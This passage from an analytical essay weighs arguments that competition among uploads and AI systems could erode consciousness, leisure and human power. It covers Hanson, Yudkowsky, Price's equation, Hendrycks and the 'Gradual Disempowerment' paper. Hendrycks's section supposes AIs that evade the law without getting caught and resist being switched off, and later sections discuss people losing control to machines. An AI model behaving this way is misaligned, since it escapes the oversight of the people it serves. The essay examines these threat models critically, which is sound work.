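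Functionalism also has rivals. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory makes consciousness depend on how strongly a system's physical parts affect each other as a whole. On this theory, an ordinary computer has almost no consciousness, even if it perfectly simulates a brain. A society of uploads on such computers would therefore have almost no consciousness even before selection acted on it. The philosopher John Searle argued that consciousness depends on what brains physically do, so simulating a brain would not be enough to produce it, just as simulating a storm does not make anyone wet.

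Integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with integrated information, gives progressivists some support. In 2014 Larissa Albantakis and colleagues evolved simulated creatures that had to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. In harder versions of the task, the creatures evolved more integrated networks, because these could do more with the few parts available. But this advantage depended on a shortage of parts, so it may disappear if an engineer can add more.

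| View | Would uploads be conscious? | When would selection keep consciousness? |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Yes, if they broadcast as brains do | While broadcasting is the cheapest way to coordinate |
| Integrated information | Not on ordinary computers | If integrated hardware does more for its cost |
| Searle's biological view | No | While brains, or machines with the same physical powers, can compete |
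| T. H. Huxley's steam whistle | Perhaps | If it is a side effect of something useful |

Global workspace theory is the most favourable of these to Bostrom's opponents, but even under this theory the survival of consciousness depends on an engineering question. The theory also leaves open whether the surviving minds would be happy, since a mind kept alert by dread could broadcast information as well as one kept alert by curiosity.

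### Poor but glad to be alive

Robin Hanson accepts most of the economics behind Bostrom's world of all work and no fun, and worked out much of it himself in his 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*, but he doesn't think the result would be so bad. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes uploads who earn barely enough to keep running and who work for most of their waking hours. But they need never be hungry or ill, and a fine virtual house uses little computing compared with an upload's mind. Hanson expects most uploads to be copies of perhaps a few hundred extremely productive people, who would tend to like their work. He also points out that most humans who ever lived were poor, and that many of them seem to have found life worth living.

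Competition could just as easily favour workers who find their work absorbing, since bored people make mistakes. This is a good answer to Bostrom's charge of drudgery. He assumes that competition would favour dull work, and he pictures workers who get nothing out of it.

But their willingness to live this way would be weak evidence that their lives were good. Hanson himself predicted in 1994 that people who value life even when it is hard or short would come to dominate an upload population. Anyone who refused to be copied into such a life would leave no copies. Eventually, nearly everyone in the population would say that existence was worthwhile, whether or not it was.

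Hanson's forecast also assumes that nobody understands uploads well enough to change them much, a stage he thinks might last only a year or two of ordinary time. Bostrom's outsourcing scenario begins when people learn to take minds apart. Hanson may therefore be right about the first uploads without having shown anything about what replaces them.

Even if every life is worth living, competition can also leave total happiness lower than it could be. Moore pointed out, against Spencer, that more life need not mean more happiness. The same computers might support more total happiness if they ran fewer uploads with more leisure, but the larger, harder-working population would still outcompete the smaller one because it would do more work.

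### Cooperation between unequals

Wright's argument that cooperation benefits those involved may give another reason for hope, because agents that gain from cooperating might keep the moral habits that make it possible. If the agents have very unequal power, this reasoning depends on what the weaker side can offer the stronger.

Suppose two agents meet repeatedly, with a chance p of another meeting after each one. Helping costs an agent c, and its partner's help is worth b to it. An agent that always helps can expect a total of (b − c)/(1 − p). An agent that cheats gets b once, after which its partner never helps it again. Helping is the better policy when

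(b − c)/(1 − p) > b, which simplifies to pb > c.

If helping lowers the helper's fitness by 2 units and the partner's help raises it by 10, selection can favor cooperation when the chance of meeting again is above one in five. But if the partner's help adds only 1 unit, even certainty of meeting again is not enough.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks, a computer scientist who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that advanced AI systems might well cooperate with each other. But he expects people to have little to offer them as partners, and compares their relations with us to our relations with ravens.

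Hendrycks also considers other ways biologists explain kindness. Selection favours helping relatives when rb > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is the relative's gain and c is the helper's loss. (Hendrycks states this inequality backwards, but his conclusion is right.) Humans are more closely related to cows than to any AI, so AIs that favoured their kin would favour other AIs. Competition between groups can also make their members loyal, but a group of AIs has no reason to include humans who add nothing to it. Such competition can also make groups vicious to outsiders, as chimpanzee troops are.

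Economists would object that the weaker side nearly always has something to offer. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 chips or 50 loaves, and a person can make one chip or two loaves. To make a loaf, the AI gives up two chips and the person gives up half a chip. If they trade at one chip per loaf, both gain, even though the AI makes both goods faster.

This is a gap in the comparison with ravens. But gains from trade don't guarantee a living wage. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage over tractors in some work, but that work didn't earn enough to cover the cost of their feed. An AI that can take a person's land may also gain more by taking it than by trading.

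Laws could prevent that, and Hanson has argued that sharing good law with robots matters more than sharing values with them. Machines would need property rights among themselves and might extend them to us. Similar rights now protect retired people, who own a lot and produce little. But most workers expect to retire one day, while no machine would expect to become human, so machines might have less reason to protect us.

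Some people hope that more intelligent machines will be more moral. Hendrycks replies that this requires that reason can discover moral truths, that AIs act on them, and that humans benefit when they do. He imagines an AI that concludes it should maximise pleasure and therefore replaces people with machines that feel more of it. That would be a disaster for humans, but if the AI was right about morality, the resulting future would not be the valueless one that Bostrom fears.

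### Heirs of human civilisation

Kurzweil's argument that machines will share our values because they descend from us has more support now than it had in 2001. Developers train language models on human writing, then train them further to behave as people prefer. The models therefore begin with human concepts, including kindness and fairness, even though nobody has copied a brain. If such models design their successors, they will at least start with some of what we care about.

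But a lineage can lose traits it started with, as tapeworms lost their gut. Kurzweil's argument requires machines to pass on their values faithfully, but faithful inheritance also makes selection more effective, because machines with more competitive values can pass those on just as faithfully.

### When does selection operate?

An equation that the American scientist George Price published in 1970 separates what selection does to a population from what happens as traits are passed on. Let z be some measurable trait, w the number of copies an individual leaves, and w̄ the average of w. Let Δz be the difference between an individual's trait and the average trait of its copies. Then

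change in mean trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. It equals the average of w × z, minus the product of the averages of w and z. E(wΔz) is the average of w × Δz.

Suppose there are two uploads. One takes four hours of leisure a day and leaves one copy, and the other takes none and leaves three. Average leisure is two hours, and the average number of copies, w̄, is also two. The covariance between leisure and copies is (1 × 4 + 3 × 0)/2 − 2 × 2 = −2, and dividing by w̄ gives a change in average leisure of −1 hour. Counting directly gives the same result, since the four copies take 4, 0, 0 and 0 hours of leisure, an average of one.

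Now suppose every copy learns to take half an hour more leisure than its original. The second term is then +0.5, so average leisure falls only to an hour and a half. Enough learning of this kind could offset selection completely, and learning to take less leisure would add to the decline.

There is no selection if the covariance is zero, which happens if both uploads leave the same number of copies or take the same amount of leisure to begin with. Selection therefore cannot act on a population made up of exact copies of one upload. If the population is mixed, however, exact copying makes only the second term zero and does not weaken selection.

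Perry Metzger thought that selection would continue wherever resources were limited and competitors could pass on their characteristics, and he compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity. Yudkowsky replied in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), using Price's equation to ask how strong that selection would be.

Corporations compete and sometimes go bankrupt, but they don't pass on their characteristics well. A new subsidiary doesn't get a copy of its parent's chief executive, for example. If a company's descendants hardly resemble it four generations later, selection can't accumulate for much longer than that. Copying DNA introduces only about one error per hundred million letters in each generation, so a gene with a 3 per cent advantage can spread over 768 generations, and another can then build on it. Yudkowsky concluded that people design nearly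 everything complicated about a corporation, and that bankruptcy then removes some of the results.

Yudkowsky's other example is a microscopic machine that copies itself from encrypted instructions. Changing a single bit would scramble all the instructions, so a mutant would almost certainly not work. Machines might still pass on some assembly errors without changing the instructions. He imagined one such error that lets a machine copy itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000.

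This matters very little. The faster machines would need about 100 million doublings to double in number relative to the others. After fewer than 270 doublings, a single machine would have more descendants than there are atoms in the visible universe, and the faster machines would have gained only about two parts in a million on the others. Selection could continue only if machines kept dying and making room for new ones, so Yudkowsky included frequent births among his conditions, along with lasting differences in reproduction and accurate inheritance over many generations.

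This is a strong answer to Metzger but a weaker one to Bostrom. Yudkowsky listed what evolution needs to build complex adaptations, and Bostrom's scenarios don't require it to build any. Engineers can design the modules, and selection only has to favor some over others. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that if a single self-copying machine loses the circuit that makes it stop, its descendants could overrun everything without evolving any further.

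Bostrom had already considered exact copying in the 2004 paper. He accepted that uploads could check each copy before running it, and that error-correcting codes could make accidental mutations negligible. But new variants would still appear when people combined modules from different minds, added new abilities, or learned and grew up. To prevent this, a society might have to ban experiments and stay the same forever, which he considered undesirable in itself. He also thought some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if it made them fitter, so they would multiply even if no new variant arose.

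Bostrom suggested in a footnote that an upload could protect its values by appointing a trusted copy to reverse any change the upload would not have approved of beforehand. In a 2010 paper on emulated brains, Shulman described a more drastic method, in which copies could be made from one emulation whose loyalties had been thoroughly tested, and could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before experience changed their values.

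Such a group would have almost no variation inside it, and so almost no internal selection, but there could still be selection among groups. A group that copied a hard worker would outgrow one that copied a poet, even though both copied their founders faithfully. Perfect copying protects good values only if the groups that hold them can also compete, or if something limits the competition.

### Natural selection among AI systems

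Hendrycks extended the worry to AI systems that people might build without uploading anyone. He started from the three conditions for natural selection that Richard Lewontin set out in 1970 (variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction). AI systems meet all three, since developers build many different models, base new ones on old ones, and abandon those that customers don't use.

He then argued that competition would favour selfish systems. One company might tell its AI never to break the law, and another might tell its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will sometimes make more money, and other companies will copy it. Systems that are hard to switch off, or that people have become attached to, will also tend to last longer.

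Hendrycks therefore went further than Bostrom, who in 2004 was agnostic about which minds would be fittest. His evidence is mostly analogy, with examples from lions, cuckoos and web browsers. His best evidence comes from the history of AI. In 1997 the chess program Deep Blue used explicit rules that its designers could inspect. Developers later preferred systems that learned for themselves because these worked better, even though nobody fully understood how they made decisions. This shows that people will give up a safety property for better performance, but not that they would keep using systems that worked against them.

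A small case fits his prediction about attachment. In August 2025, OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from its chatbot, then brought it back for paying customers within days because so many users complained. This didn't depend on the model having desires. But the company could have refused, so the episode shows only that popularity can help a model stay available.

Hendrycks wrote that once the three conditions hold, the only question left is how intense the selection is. Yudkowsky's calculations suggest that this question is most of the problem. Hendrycks says that car designs and musical genres also meet the conditions, but nobody expects them to take over the world. He replies that these aren't agents. He doesn't measure how strongly selection acts on AI systems compared with the deliberate choices of their developers. He thinks the contrast is misleading because competition constrains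 those choices. This is partly true, but customers and regulators also affect what sells.

His definition of selfishness is also very broad, covering any behaviour that spreads a system's information at the expense of humans, with or without intent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop smarter AIs that happen to be harder to understand. By this standard, a program that puts a bookkeeper out of work is selfish too. Selfish systems in this sense may well spread, but that is much less alarming than it sounds.

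Hendrycks also criticised progressivists in his own field, including the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who finds consolation in a universe that moves from lower to higher complexity, and Sutton, whom he accused of conflating evolution with goodness. He argued that even by the standards of people who want AI to fill the cosmos, a mistake could forfeit everything, whereas each year of delay would put at most a few galaxies out of reach.

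He advised against building AIs that can suffer or giving them rights for the next several decades. That is sensible while people remain in charge and benefit from what the machines do. But if people then lost control to those machines, the result would be close to Bostrom's uninhabited society.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue, like Bostrom, that something valuable has lasted because it was useful and might not last once it stops being useful. They apply this to institutions. They accept that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but think much of this is because these systems need people to work and think for them. Firms need customers with wages, and governments need taxpayers. If AI does the work instead, that need disappears, and the benefits to people may disappear too.

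Their scenario requires no uploads, no sudden jump in AI capabilities and no machine that plots against anyone. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. Students stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes employers rely on machines even more. People might use the state to protect themselves, but companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence it. A government funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen to voters.

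The authors distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy. For example, if an economy grows from 100 units to 1,000 while the share paid to workers falls from 60 per cent to 6, workers receive 60 units both times. In absolute disempowerment, machines bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford to live.

Kulveit and colleagues cite figures showing that workers have received around 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and that consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. These figures support their claim that the economy now depends on people. They can't show what would happen if it didn't, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has seen such a society. Countries that live on oil are perhaps the closest examples. The political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001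 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. But Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, has remained one, so a state that no longer depends on its citizens' work can still serve them if its institutions are strong enough.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a different disaster from Bostrom's. It measures alignment by what humans want, so humanity's permanent loss of power counts as a catastrophe even if the machines flourish. Bostrom would count conscious, happy machines as at least a partly good outcome. Someone can therefore accept everything in the paper and still doubt that disempowerment leads to a world without value.

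Other researchers soon took up the scenario. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns it into a flowchart in which AI spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford basic necessities. The paper concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs. The flowchart makes the steps clearer but adds no evidence that they will occur.

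*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the paper and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. But workers could keep a good deal of power if progress stopped short of replacing them completely. For example, if every bakery still needed one human inspector and machines did everything else, bakeries would become cheaper to open. More of them would then compete for the same inspectors, whose wages would rise. Workers would lose this advantage only when machines could also inspect the bread.

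Another objection is that people with loyal AI advisers would see the danger and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough. For example, a loyal adviser to a factory owner may correctly recommend replacing the workers because the owner's competitors will replace theirs. But loyal advisers could also make it easier for owners, workers and voters to negotiate a common policy. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. That is a reason to look for one, but it doesn't show that none exists.
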